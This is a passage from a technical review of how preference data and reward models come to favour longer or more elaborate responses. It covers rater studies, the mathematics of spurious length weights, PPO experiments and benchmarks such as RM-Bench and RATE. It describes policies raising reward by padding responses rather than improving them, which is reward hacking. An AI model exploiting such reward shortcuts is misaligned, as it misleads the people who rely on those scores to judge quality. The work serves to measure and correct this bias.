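How strongly a dataset appears to favour longer responses therefore depends on who rated them and what those raters asked for. Hauptvogel and colleagues found that choosing the longer response matched human raters' preferences about 52% of the time in one dataset and 70% in another. The PRISM weight comes from late-2023 models whose answers were capped in length. Half of those answers were no longer than 57 words, so the weight provides little evidence about whether people would prefer 900 words to 600.

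### Vocabulary and sentences

The evidence on vocabulary and sentence structure is much thinner. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found a weight on lexical diversity of −0.07 points, which is practically zero given that their standard errors for other features range from 0.16 to 0.31. They also detected no variation between people in this weight, so opposite tastes are probably not cancelling out. A more likely problem is that MTLD, the measure of lexical diversity, is noisy in answers this short, and noise pulls a weight towards zero. In French votes, by contrast, Zilinskas and colleagues identify vocabulary variety and bold text as the two most stable correlates of winning.

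#### Reviewers of scientific papers

Zheng asked whether reviewers for ICLR, the machine-learning conference, still reward elaborate vocabulary now that a language model can produce it at no effort. The data cover 124,615 human reviews of 32,638 submissions from 2018 to 2025. If long words predict high scores less well in 2025 than in 2018, either the reviewers have changed or the papers have. To separate the two, Zheng used 81,850 machine reviews of submissions from the same years. One family of language models had produced them all in early 2025 with one prompt, so the machine judged every year's papers by the same standard. Writing $\beta$ for the weight on a text feature, the estimated change in the reviewers' own standard is

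$$\Delta\beta_{\text{human}} - \Delta\beta_{\text{machine}}.$$

The main vocabulary measure counts syllables in long words that aren't technical terms of the field. Its weight in human scores fell from 0.142 in 2018 to −0.015 in 2025, while its weight in machine scores went from 0.080 to 0.082. Single years are noisy (the human figure was already 0.018 in 2020), so combining years is safer. The figures below give the change in review score, in standard deviations, when a feature rises from its median to its 90th percentile.

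| Feature of the abstract | Humans, 2018–2020 | Humans, 2023–2025 | Machine, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long words outside the field's vocabulary | 0.075 | 0.002 | 0.094 |
| Long technical terms | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| Variation in sentence length | 0.045 | 0.052 | −0.001 |

Of these features, human reviewers still reward only variation in sentence length. The subtraction works only if changes in the papers shift the human and machine weights by similar amounts. Zheng requires only that the changes don't push the weights in opposite directions, which is too weak. If new kinds of papers lowered the human weight a lot and the machine weight a little, the difference would look like a change of taste. Zheng's best defence is a placebo test that put forty lists of random words through the same analysis. Their average trend was −0.0005 a year, against about −0.010 for the real measure,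 and none of the lists came close to the real trend.

Even so, the study has limited bearing on preferences between chatbot answers. The reviewers read whole papers, but Zheng measured only the abstracts. Each paper has one abstract, so the study could not make a comparison like that between several answers to one prompt, and better researchers may write differently. The effects are also tiny, with the text measures together explaining about 0.2% of the variation in human scores in 2025. Neither measure is quite what an audit needs, since a text can repeat the same long words and sentences of varied length can all have simple grammar.

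The warning about old data does carry over, because a reward model trained on choices people made in 2019 would learn what people rewarded then. The machine reviewer's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.245. Zheng considers this close to the usual agreement between two human reviewers, so a check of overall agreement would have missed the difference in what the machine and human reviewers reward.

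#### Readers of short stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closer to ordinary preference data. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words, both written from the same premise, and chose the one they preferred in each pair. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and twenty compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The first model in each comparison is trained to reason before it answers. The shorter the reasoning model's sentences were relative to the other model's, the more readers chose its story, with a correlation of −0.59 across the 60 pairs.

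This result comes mainly from the GPT pairs. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average, and the correlation within these pairs was −0.55. The two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of nearly equal length, and their pairs showed no detectable trend. This is weak evidence of a real difference between the families, because with only 20 pairs, the DeepSeek correlation of −0.25 has a 95% interval from about −0.62 to 0.22, which includes the GPT correlation.

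A stronger reason to distrust the −0.59 correlation for sentence length is that the readers barely agreed with each other. Any two of them made the same overall choice 51.9% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. An average of seven such readers has a reliability of roughly 0.22, and even a perfectly measured feature should not correlate with that average at more than the square root of 0.22, about 0.47. Either the agreement figure is too low by chance or the correlation is too high. An inflated correlation would not be surprising, since sentence length had the strongest association of the several features the study tested. Short sentences may also stand in for something else, such as more dialogue.

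Across all 60 pairs of these stories, longer stories tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.34. Within each model family the correlation was positive, though too weak to distinguish from zero. The pooled correlation was negative because DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer stories than its rival and tended to lose, while GPT-5 wrote shorter ones and tended to win.

For lexical diversity, the correlations with preference were −0.04 for MATTR and −0.25 for MTLD. Neither is statistically significant, though the MTLD correlation falls just short of the threshold, which is about 0.254 for 60 pairs. These results don't show that vocabulary is unimportant to readers of fiction.

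### Why raters might respond to visible features

People who rate an answer often can't check whether it is correct, so they have to rely on what they can see. Chen and colleagues describe this with the lens model, a theory from the 1950s in which a judge infers a hidden quality from visible cues. Length is one such cue, and of the twelve features, it best predicted participants' judgments of how factual an answer was. The density of numbers and names, the feature designed to track factual content, barely predicted those judgments.

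Psychologists have found that people also form a better impression of a message when it is easy to process, whatever its substance. This is consistent with the behaviour of the readers who preferred stories with shorter sentences. It doesn't explain why anyone would reward long words, but the effort they suggest might. Elaborate prose once took time to write, so it was some evidence of care. In the abstracts that Zheng studied, the measure of long non-technical words rose by about a third between 2018 and 2025. Now that anyone can produce such prose without effort, it gives reviewers little evidence of care. Zheng says that the results are consistent with this account, but a change in taste would produce the same results.

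In an experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive and how complex language models' outputs were. People preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness distorted their judgements of errors.

Raters' explanations are a poor guide to how these features affect their choices. PRISM participants also rated how much each quality had mattered in their choice. These ratings closely followed how well they thought the answer performed on that quality (a standardised association of 0.55), but were almost unrelated to the answer's length (0.026 in the same analysis). An audit therefore has to measure the features directly.

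#### Longer answers may be more complete

The weight on length may instead reflect completeness, especially in answers as short as PRISM's. Participants' comments support this. According to the search rules, 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers and 7% asked for shorter ones. Nearly a third praised an answer for its detail, and 12% praised one for its brevity.

The changes in the weight on length also fit a preference for complete answers. A long prompt usually contains more to respond to, and a fair answer on a controversial topic has to cover several positions. But raters who use length as a cue might behave the same way, because they can't easily check answers on controversial topics.

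None of the twelve features measures completeness. An answer can be relevant and well formed and still omit half of what the user needed, so the length coefficient includes any credit raters gave for fuller content. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary visible features separately from independently assessed qualities. Until someone runs it, 5.56 points is best read as an upper estimate of length bias in this dataset, and the true figure is probably lower.

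### Instructions to raters

Dataset builders can also try to prevent the problem when they collect the choices. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets ask raters to judge length and complexity separately from quality. In *HelpSteer* (2023), overall helpfulness correlated with correctness and coherence at more than 0.6, and with complexity and verbosity at just over 0.2. These are pooled correlations between raters' impressions, so they can't show whether extra words changed any rater's judgment of helpfulness.

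*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed guidelines for raters, along with more than 40,000 preference pairs. Raters score each response from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, then say which response is better and by how much. The complexity scale runs from language that a child under six could follow to language that requires postgraduate expertise. Raters judge verbosity relative to the request, so two responses of equal length can get different scores.

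Normally, neither of these scores should directly affect the choice. Raters deal with the consequences of length and complexity under other headings:

| Problem | Where raters penalise it |
|---|---|
| Too short, with important information missing | Correctness and completeness |
| Padded with irrelevant detail | Clarity |
| Too basic for a request that asked for expert detail | Correctness and completeness |
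| Needlessly technical for an ordinary adult | Clarity |

This is a sensible way to separate useful words from wasted ones, but it relies on raters judging completeness without being influenced by length. The PRISM results give some reason to doubt that they can. A rater who thinks a long answer is more informative will give it a higher score for completeness while following the rules.

Raters' comments don't show clearly how well such rules work. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of written justifications discussed stylistic factors and takes this as a sign that its guidance kept raters focused on substance. That figure can hardly include length, because Wang and colleagues found words such as "concise", "detailed" or "longer" in 46.5% of the justifications from the same dataset. In HelpSteer3, whose justifications are less than half as long, the share was 31.2%, compared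 with 9.2% for words about complexity. Some of these comments are legitimate, since "detailed" can be praise for content. High agreement between raters wouldn't show that the rules work either, because raters who all favour longer answers will agree with each other. A direct test would be to have a second group judge the same pairs without the rules.

HelpSteer3 also doesn't let raters call two responses equal. When they see no difference in quality, they should mark the shorter one as slightly better. This discourages padding, but it can hide a preference for length from an auditor. Suppose a fifth of all pairs are ties and raters follow the rule every time, while in the remaining pairs the longer response wins 60% of the time. The longer response then wins 48% of all pairs, and raters appear to have almost no preference for length. Because the rule applies only to pairs marked "slightly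 better", an auditor can check for this by analysing the pairs with stronger preferences separately.

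## How a reward model comes to score length

In most preference datasets, longer responses win only somewhat more often than shorter ones, yet the scores of reward models trained on this data can correlate strongly with length. This can happen even if no rater cares about length, because length helps predict quality whenever the model measures quality imperfectly.

### When length gets no weight

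A reward model gives length no weight, even if better responses are usually longer, when two conditions hold. The first is that raters choose by quality alone, with the random errors that the Bradley–Terry formula allows for. The second is that the model measures quality exactly, can express the true relationship between quality and choice, and has unlimited data.

The reason is that the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real ones. If only quality drives the choices, all pairs with the same quality gap have the same probability, whatever their lengths. Any weight on length would make some of those predictions wrong and raise the loss. (If length and quality were perfectly correlated, no pair could tell them apart, but real data are never that extreme.)

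A correlation between length and quality is therefore not enough to make a reward model score length; one of the other conditions has to fail. In the simplest case, raters reward length, and even a perfectly fitted model would reproduce that preference. But a model can also give weight to length when raters ignore it completely.

### When the model measures quality imperfectly

Take the difference in quality and the difference in length between the two responses in each pair, and scale both to a variance of 1. Let their correlation be 0.5. The reward model has no direct access to quality, only to a signal that equals quality plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. The signal then has a variance of 2, a covariance of 1 with quality and a covariance of 0.5 with length. The best linear prediction of quality puts a weight $a$ on the signal and $b$ on length, where

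$$2a + 0.5b = 1, \qquad 0.5a + b = 0.5.$$

The solution is $a = 0.43$ and $b = 0.29$. Without the noise, the first equation becomes $a + 0.5b = 1$, and the weights are 1 and 0. (A Bradley–Terry fit changes the scale of the weights but not their ratio, provided the differences follow bell curves.)

Length has no effect of its own in this example. The reward model gives it weight because, of two responses with the same signal, the longer one is better on average. But padding a response by one standard deviation then raises its score by 0.29, as much as improving its quality by two-thirds of a standard deviation.

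The noisier the signal, the more the prediction relies on length:

| Variance of the noise | Weight on the signal | Weight on length | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Quality and length correlate at 0.5 in every row, but the score's correlation with length, in the last column, rises towards 1 as the model's information about quality gets worse. In the first row, the score puts no weight on length but still correlates with it at 0.5, because better responses tend to be longer. A correlation with length therefore doesn't by itself show that the model rewards length.

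### Two routes to a spurious weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give a more general account. They divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine its real quality, and spurious ones, which don't. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of these features, and that changing only the spurious ones would leave people's preferences unchanged. They also assume that score differences stay small, so that a straight line can replace the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve. The line stays within 0.02 of the curve when the scores differ by less than one point.

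They analyse DPO, but training a reward model is a special case of the same mathematics. With one measure of quality and one of length, their solution for the weight on length reduces to

$$w_{\ell} = \frac{2\,(V_q\, m_{\ell} - C\, m_q)}{V_q V_{\ell} - C^2}.$$

Here $m_q$ and $m_\ell$ are the average differences in quality and length between chosen and rejected responses, $V_q$ and $V_\ell$ are the averages of the squared differences, and $C$ is the average product of the two differences.

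The numerator has two terms, one for each route by which Moya and colleagues say a reward model comes to score length. One is a mean difference, which exists when chosen responses are longer on average. The other, which they call correlation leakage, exists when length correlates with real quality. They prove that if either is present, length "generically" gets a nonzero weight, meaning unless the two terms cancel.

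Exact cancellation occurs under the ideal conditions at the start of this section. If raters follow quality alone, with a true weight $w$, and score differences are small, then $m_q = wV_q/2$ and $m_\ell = wC/2$. Substituting these into the numerator gives zero. The chosen responses are longer on average, but only by as much as their quality explains. *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, an informal account of the paper by its authors, therefore goes too far in suggesting that spurious features get weight even when the labels match quality perfectly, since they get weight when something disturbs this cancellation.

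Noise in the model's measure of quality is one such disturbance. In the earlier example it doubles $V_q$ but changes neither $C$ nor the two averages, so the terms no longer cancel. A taste for length among raters is another, because it raises $m_\ell$. The formula covers this case too, since it depends only on averages over the labelled pairs and not on why the raters chose as they did. The table below shows the effect of changing $m_\ell$ when the model measures quality exactly, with $V_q = V_\ell = 1$, $C = 0.5$ and $m_q = 0.2$:

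| Average length advantage of chosen responses | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (what quality explains) | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.00 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

In the last row, the model learns to penalise length even though chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. Better responses are still usually longer, so for the averages to match, longer responses must have won less often than their quality deserved. This could happen if raters disliked long responses, or if someone had removed pairs in which the longer response won. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which applies the same framework to factual content and writing style, also notes that cancelling the mean difference does not remove bias that arises through correlation. Singhal and colleagues may have seen this effect when they balanced their data by length, as the correlation between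 length and reward turned slightly negative in two of three datasets.

Stopping training early can also leave some weight on length, even if the model measures quality exactly. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. With the numbers in the first row of the table, that difference is half as large for length as for quality, so length initially gets half as much weight as quality, which later steps have to remove. Moya and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the labels depended only on causal features, but spurious features were correlated with them. The weights on the spurious features overshot their predicted values and then drifted down, but were still too high after 15,000 steps. Developers often train reward models for only one or two passes through the data.

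### Why more data from the same source does not help

The weight on length depends on averages over the source of the data. Collecting more pairs from that source makes the estimates of those averages more precise and moves the fitted weight closer to its limit, but that limit is not zero. Moya and colleagues therefore split a model's error on new data into a part that shrinks as the training set grows and a part that comes from the change in conditions and does not shrink.

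They tested this with a small neural network whose inputs mixed causal and spurious features, so the network had to separate them itself. When they reversed the spurious correlation in the test data, accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between invented hotels. The right choice depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities, but in the training data, irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size had a 0.99 correlation with the hotel's true value. The model was right 92% of the time on similar pairs, 74% when the irrelevant details were uncorrelated with value, and 64% when they favoured the worse hotel. The training correlation was far stronger than any plausible link between length and quality, so the experiment shows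 that the mechanism can operate in a language model, but not how large its effect is in ordinary preference data.

A reward model's spurious weight on length does little harm while longer responses tend to be better, but reinforcement learning can break that correlation by making responses longer without improving them.

Adding data from different sources may help when adding more from the same source does not. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that spurious features emerge more readily when only a few language models generate the pairs. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models predicts the label. The paper compared data from a single pair of models with data from a larger pool, keeping the prompts and the quality gap the same. The two datasets produced substantially different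 reward accuracies and margins during training. The paper takes this as a sign that data from the single pair of models exposed signals unrelated to quality, but the comparison doesn't identify those signals, so they may or may not include length.

### The 2023 evidence on length

Singhal and colleagues did the most detailed early work on how real reward models come to score length. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets labelled in different ways. Human raters labelled WebGPT, and upvotes determined the preferred answers to technical questions in Stack. For RLCD, a language model wrote the chosen and rejected responses under different instructions, for example by adding a request to be unhelpful to the prompt for the rejected one.

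They first checked how often the longer response was chosen. They then trained a reward model on each dataset, had it score eight responses to each prompt, and measured the correlation between score and length within each set of eight.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
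| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The figures 55.7% and 0.72 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. A reward model that scored only length would have a correlation of 1 with length and still be right only 55.7% of the time.

A rough calculation puts them on the same scale. If a score is the best linear prediction of raters' preferences from a set of features that includes length, its errors are uncorrelated with length. It follows that

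$$\text{corr}(\text{score}, \text{length}) = \frac{\text{corr}(\text{preference}, \text{length})}{\text{corr}(\text{score}, \text{preference})}.$$

If the differences are normally distributed, an accuracy of $p$ corresponds to a correlation of $\sin(\pi(p - \tfrac{1}{2}))$. For WebGPT, this formula gives 0.18 for length and 0.35 for the reward model, so the expected correlation between score and length is about 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.51 for Stack and 0.49 for RLCD.

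So even a reward model that made the best use of its limited information would produce scores that correlated with length at about 0.5. On Stack, this accounts for nearly all of the measured 0.55. The WebGPT and RLCD models exceeded this expected correlation, which may mean that they relied on length more than the data justified. But the comparison is loose, because the accuracies come from pairs in the dataset and the correlations from new responses. Eight responses from one language model may differ less in quality than the pairs in the dataset, in which case length would explain more of the variation in their scores.

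#### Which pairs the model learned from

To find out where the correlation came from, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes through the data and recorded the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's for each pair. They averaged this difference over the second to fifth passes and called it the model's confidence in that pair. Confidence was near zero for most pairs, so the model had learned little from them.

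They then grouped the pairs by confidence and calculated how often the longer response was chosen in each group. The longer response had usually been chosen in the pairs that the model got confidently right, and the shorter one in those it got confidently wrong. They concluded that reward models may depend too heavily on a small set of easy pairs in which length predicts the right answer.

The pattern is good evidence that the models used length, but weaker evidence that the easy pairs were the cause. A score that depends strongly on length, for whatever reason, will be confidently right when the longer response won and confidently wrong when it lost. A better test is to change which pairs the model trains on. When Singhal and colleagues trained only on low-confidence pairs, the correlation between length and reward fell in all three datasets, but in WebGPT it fell only to 0.67, so easy pairs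 can't be the whole explanation there.

#### How much of the gain in reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues then trained language models with PPO to raise these scores. Average output length grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Average reward rose too, and they wanted to know how much it would have risen without the change in length.

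"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" sorts the responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and measures the gain in reward within each bin. The average of these gains, weighted by the number of responses in each bin, is the part of the improvement not due to length. Suppose that before training 80% of responses are short and score 0, while 20% are long and score 1. After training, 20% are short and score 0.1, while 80% are long and score 1.1. The average reward has risen by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, but the gain within each bin is only 0.1, so about 14% of the improvement is not due to length.

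In the real data, that share was 2% for WebGPT, 53% for Stack and 27% for RLCD. The Stack figure is hard to compare because responses there were already close to the maximum length. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training were similar in length. When Singhal and colleagues kept the trained model closer to its starting point, the lengths overlapped more and the WebGPT share rose to 15%.

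These percentages describe the reward, not the quality of the responses. In one of the paper's examples, the starting model answers that a magnet would separate paper cups from plastic cups. After training, the model correctly chooses iron nails and aluminium nails, then explains the other options at length. In another example, the model gives much the same reason why adults don't roll out of bed before and after training, but the later response adds safety concerns, personal choice and medical conditions. The method could attribute the higher reward in both examples to length, although training corrected a wrong answer only in the first.

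#### A reward for length alone

Finally, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one that measured only length:

$$R^{*}(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. This reward is highest at the target and falls on either side of it. A panel of language models standing in for human raters then compared the results with the starting model's responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won:

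| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| PPO with the length-only reward and no penalty for drifting from the starting model | 53% | 58% | 51% |

The reward models, trained on thousands of preference pairs, did no better than a formula that does not use the words of the response. This result counts heavily against the models, but the judges were language models and may have favoured length.

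But the judges' preference for length doesn't explain all the results in the table. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, whereas PPO with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the penalty for drift made the responses even longer, but they won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and other unnatural padding, so the easiest remaining way to write more is to add description. If so, the length-only reward improved the content indirectly, and some of the length that the learned reward models favoured may also have been useful.

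### What other work confirms and qualifies

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) independently reported the same tendency in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, used it to score 4,000 outputs, and found that scores rose strongly with length. Because they show the outputs in a single plot, some of the relationship may come from differences between prompts, so Singhal and colleagues' comparison within prompts is better evidence.

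Whether a reward model favours long or short responses depends on the preferences it is trained on. When Singhal and colleagues trained one only on Anthropic's harmlessness data, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO didn't make the responses longer. A short refusal is often the safest response, so training on such preferences would tend to teach the model to score shorter responses higher.

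Outputs also grew longer with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. Average length rose from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than one with 7 billion. Both sizes are small by current standards, and the noisy-quality example suggests that a model with much better information about quality would rely less on length, though it would still learn any preference for length that its raters had.

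Researchers have so far tested the theory mainly on data built for the purpose. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, come closer to ordinary preference data by inserting emojis into real chatbot responses, so that the safer response usually has more of them. But they control how the emojis relate to the labels, and they leave natural preference data to future work. None of these studies measured how much of a real reward model's weight on length comes from raters' taste and how much from imperfect information about quality.

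### Vocabulary and sentence structure

The same formulas apply to varied vocabulary or complex sentences if those features help to predict which response wins, but none of the experiments in this section tested either. Singhal et al. and Shen et al. measured length, while Moya et al. used simulated features, hotel details and emojis.

The formula for the expected correlation gives a rough idea of how large a correlation to look for. If always choosing the response with the more varied vocabulary were right for 52% of pairs, the scores of a reward model with 70% accuracy should correlate with lexical diversity at about 0.11. If the rule were right for 55% of pairs, the expected correlation would be about 0.27. Both figures include any correlation that comes from genuine quality.

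The evidence about human choices doesn't settle which direction to expect, since the PRISM ratings and the French votes give conflicting results on lexical diversity. Zheng found a preference for long words in a machine reviewer, which is the closest evidence about machine scores. But that model was prompted to write reviews, so its behaviour is weak evidence about a reward model trained on preference pairs.

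Singhal and colleagues' two basic measurements would be easy to repeat for lexical diversity and syntactic complexity. They are how often the response with more varied vocabulary or longer dependencies is preferred, and how strongly each feature correlates with reward among responses to the same prompt. Both measurements need to hold length constant.

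## Testing a trained reward model for dependence on surface features

Testing a reward model for dependence on surface features requires access only to its scores, not to its weights or training data. The weakest test measures the correlation between the scores and a feature. A stronger test checks whether the model still scores the right response higher when relying on the feature would favour the wrong one. The strongest test changes the feature and measures how much the score changes.

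### Correlation among responses to one prompt

Singhal and colleagues used the correlation test on their 2023 models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72 among responses to the same prompt. In *PiKa*, a dataset of difficult prompts, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker correlation of 0.31 between length and a reward model's scores for five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest response got the top score for 30.8% of prompts, against 20% by chance.

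The correlation of 0.31 comes from pooling responses across prompts, so it could partly reflect differences between prompts. The share of prompts on which the longest response scored highest, 30.8%, avoids this problem because it compares only responses to the same prompt. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, that share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 within each prompt, so pooling changed little.

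Part of the drop in correlation since 2023 may come from the responses rather than the reward model. The top-scoring response was on average only 7.5% longer than the lowest-scoring one. Together with the correlation of 0.28, this implies that lengths within a set had a standard deviation of only about 11%. When lengths vary so little, other differences account for more of the variation in scores, so the correlation falls even if the reward model gives length the same weight.

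Reward scores can also fall as length increases. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They then grouped the correct solutions by length and averaged the scores in each group. The baseline models, which lacked the paper's proposed correction, gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions. Errors can't explain this, because every solution compared was correct. But the solutions answered different problems, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Bradley–Terry training also leaves the general level of scores for each prompt undetermined, so score differences between problems may be arbitrary. Scoring short and long correct solutions to the same problem would be a better test.

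Even within one prompt, score and length can be correlated when the model gives length no weight, as the previous section showed, and uncorrelated when it does give length weight. In the example where the model learned a weight of −0.27 on length, the correlation is exactly zero because the penalty cancels the advantage that longer responses get from their quality.

A test for dependence on vocabulary or syntax also has to hold length constant. The tester can do this with the kind of regression that Chen and colleagues ran on the PRISM ratings, using the reward model's scores in place of the human ratings.

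### Accuracy when the longer response is wrong

A tester with labelled pairs can compare the model's accuracy when the preferred response is longer with its accuracy when it is shorter. A large gap suggests dependence on length, but some gap is normal even without it. Suppose again that quality and length correlate at 0.5, that the model's measure of quality contains noise as large as the variation in quality itself, and that the labels always favour the better response. A model that gives length no weight is then right on 77% of pairs in which the better response is longer and 70% of the others. The second group is harder because its differences in quality are smaller.

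*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on purpose-built pairs of responses. For general questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with factual errors, and people checked both. For mathematics and code, each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, taken from several GPT-4o attempts at the same question. A further set of pairs tests whether the reward model prefers safe responses. GPT-4o then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists.

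The benchmark compares each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one. In the hard setting, the wrong response has the more elaborate style, so a preference for long or formatted text leads to the wrong choice. In the easy setting, the right response has the more elaborate style, and in the normal setting the styles match. These were some of the accuracies in 2024, when guessing would have given 50%:

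| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested, but it did worse than guessing in the hard setting. On hard mathematics pairs it was right only 28.4% of the time. SOLAR did better in the hard setting than in the easy one, so it seems to have favoured plainer responses. These scores are two years old and are better evidence of what the benchmark can detect than of how current reward models behave.

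A low hard accuracy can mean that a model strongly rewards elaborate responses or that it barely penalises errors. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing remark to the false sentence raised it to 4.66, which is 0.18 points above the correct sentence. If the model had penalised the error by 0.2 points, the padded false sentence would have scored below the correct one.

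The hard setting also doesn't isolate length. Some of its comparisons add Markdown, and others compare a short plain response with a long formatted one. In the general questions, even the detailed plain-text responses differ in length, averaging 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong. A tester interested in length should therefore report the comparison between concise and detailed plain text separately. Those responses still differ somewhat in content, since GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones.

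### Shortcuts in the benchmark itself

A reward model's biases can also raise its benchmark score. If the wrong responses in a test set are usually longer, a model that favours shorter responses will look accurate. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such patterns. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false. Statistical tests then select the patterns that predict the label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

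They applied this search to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models with six subsets:

| Subset | Patterns that predicted the label |
|---|---|
| Focus | Mostly length and formatting, on the rejected side |
| Safety | Refusals, especially apologetic ones |
| Ties | Length |
| Math | An instructional opening |
| Factuality | Markdown headings |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates |

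In the Ties subset, the odds ratio for length was 2.0, meaning the odds of one label doubled when the pattern was present. For apologetic refusals in the Safety subset, it was 161. This high ratio is less of a concern because refusing is often the right response to a harmful request. The Focus result matters more for length, since a reward model could gain accuracy there by penalising long responses.

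Ravuru and Srivastava describe these patterns as known biases of reward models, but they didn't score the data with a reward model, so the patterns describe only the benchmark. They did test whether text classifiers depend on such patterns. They found ten patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, then edited each pattern out of the text and measured the change in the classifiers' predictions. BERT depended on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. The one pattern that neither depended on had an odds ratio of 10, so a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model has learned it.

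The same method could test for complexity features, because a program can check whether a response's MATTR is above some threshold. But Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the search misses shortcuts that a simple true-or-false expression can't capture.

### Rewriting a response and rewriting it back

Two versions of a response that differ in only one feature form a counterfactual pair, and the difference between their scores is the effect of that feature. Language models can produce such pairs in bulk, but they also change things that nobody asked them to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting each response twice. To measure the effect of length, the procedure is as follows:

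1. Ask a language model to make a short response longer and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to make the longer version shorter again and change nothing else.
3. Subtract the score of the shortened version from the score of the longer one.
4. For responses that start out long, shorten first and then lengthen, and again subtract the shorter version's score from the longer one's.
5. Average the differences.

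Both versions in each comparison have passed through the rewriter, so both contain its usual side effects, such as corrected spelling. The original response's score does not affect the result.

In one example from Reber and colleagues, a reward model called ArmoRM scored a carelessly typed answer about the history of shooting games at 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. Comparing the longer rewrite with the original gives a length effect of 0.038, but comparing the two rewrites gives only 0.007. Most of the gain seems to have come from tidier writing. Across the eight randomly chosen length examples that the paper prints for this dataset, the first comparison averages 0.019 and the second 0.002. Eight examples are too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show that comparing an original with a single rewrite can be badly misleading.

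Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where the true effect should be about zero. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's scores. Comparing the original reviews with each other gave a negative effect because the ones that began with a vowel also had the errors. A single rewrite also gave a negative effect, because the rewriter corrected the errors while changing the opening. Both estimates got worse as the number of errors rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

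#### Which errors cancel

Suppose a plain response scores $r$. Making its language more complex changes the score by $e$, the effect that the tester wants to know. The rewriter also polishes the text, which adds $p$, and makes it longer, which adds $h$. Simplifying the language again removes the complexity and the extra length but leaves the polish:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | $r$ |
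| Complex rewrite | $r + e + p + h$ |
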